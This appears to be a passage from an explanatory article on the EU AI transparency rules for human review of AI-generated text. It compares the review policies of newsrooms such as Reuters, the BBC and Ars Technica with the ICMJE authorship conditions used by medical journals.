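Authorities can draw on complaints, which anyone can file, and on the descriptions of review staff that signatories other than media companies have to provide. If a website publishes 200 AI articles a day and employs one reviewer for eight hours, the reviewer has 2.4 minutes per article. An authority could conclude from this alone that most of the reviews were cursory. It would have much more trouble showing this for a site that publishes ten articles a day and skims them all. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (June 2026), Garina expected much to depend on how national authorities interpret the rules in practice.

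There are good reasons not to let officials demand an article's review history. They could see which editor hesitated over a story about a minister and what the lawyers wanted removed. Review notes may also reveal a confidential source. The Code provides that its rules on review must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources.

Publishers are also liable for much of what they print. A newspaper that defames someone can't defend itself by pointing out that an AI wrote the sentence, so it has a reason to check AI-written text whatever the AI Act requires. And if every article produced with AI carried a label, including those that an editor had spent a day on, readers would soon learn to ignore the label.

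Existing liability gives publishers little reason to check for errors such as a wrong relapse figure in a newspaper article about a medicine. Defamation law protects people's reputations, and the wrong figure damages nobody's. A patient who stopped taking the medicine because of the article would find it hard to win a case against the newspaper.

The argument from editorial freedom is much stronger, but it doesn't justify dropping the reference to the approved version. A publisher could record a date and a content hash without revealing anything about sources or newsroom discussions, and could keep that record private unless someone complained about a particular article. The record would establish whether the published text was the one the editor approved, though not whether the editor had read it carefully. Keeping it would be some extra work for a small publisher without suitable software,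 which may be why the experts removed the reference.

### What newsrooms require

Many newsrooms had rules on AI text before the EU did, and their rules apply whether or not a label is required. The four Norwegian newsrooms in *The GenAI Catch-22* require a person to approve AI-generated content. According to Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi's comparison, the BBC requires human review and Reuters requires its journalists to verify the content.

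"Verify" is a stricter requirement than "approve", because an editor can approve a text without checking its facts. A Reuters journalist who follows the rule has checked them, which is the minimum for human review under the EU Guidelines.

Ars Technica takes the opposite approach. When the site retracted its story with invented quotations, its editor-in-chief wrote that it doesn't permit AI-generated material unless it is clearly labelled and used to demonstrate the technology. The reporter said the quotations came from using AI for research, not drafting, so the ban didn't keep them out. A newsroom that bans AI drafting still needs to check quotations against their sources.

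| Rule | May AI draft text? | What a person must do | Must they approve an exact version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian newsrooms | Yes | Approve it before publication | No |
| Reuters | Yes, for some work | Verify all AI-generated content | No |
| BBC | Summaries and translations | Review it | No |
| Ars Technica | No, apart from labelled demonstrations | Keep it out of ordinary stories | No |
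| Medical journal editors (ICMJE) | AI may assist authors, who must disclose it | Every author approves the final version | Yes, but with no method for identifying it |

The newsroom entries are based on the rules as the newsrooms and the two studies describe them. A newsroom's publishing software may be stricter than its rules. For example, if the software cancels approval after every edit, it protects the approved text even if the newsroom's guidelines never mention versions.

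### What medical journals require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, comes closest to requiring approval of an exact text. It sets four conditions for being an author:

- contributing substantially to the research
- drafting the paper or revising it critically
- giving final approval of the version to be published
- agreeing to be accountable for the work

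An AI can't meet the last condition, so the committee doesn't allow journals to list a chatbot as an author. Authors may use AI to help write a paper, but they have to disclose this when they submit it. They are responsible for everything the AI produced, and the committee warns them to review it carefully because it can sound authoritative and still be wrong.

The third condition is older than AI writing tools and applies to every paper. It is stricter than the EU rule because every author has to approve the paper, whereas a single editor can satisfy Article 50(4), and because the approval has to cover the version the journal will publish.

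The European Commission accepts peer review as a form of human review, but reviewers usually read a manuscript that the authors then revise. If the authors use AI to rewrite the discussion section after peer review, nobody outside the team has reviewed the new text. Under the Guidelines, the earlier review would no longer support the exception for a paper on a matter of public interest, but a check of the final version by the authors or the journal might.

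The ICMJE condition also depends on what the journal does after the authors approve. Production could still alter a paper that every author had approved, much as it altered accepted papers at the *Journal of Human Evolution*. The committee doesn't say how a journal should identify the approved version. A journal could send each author the final proof, record its content hash with their approval, and ask for approval again if the proof changes.
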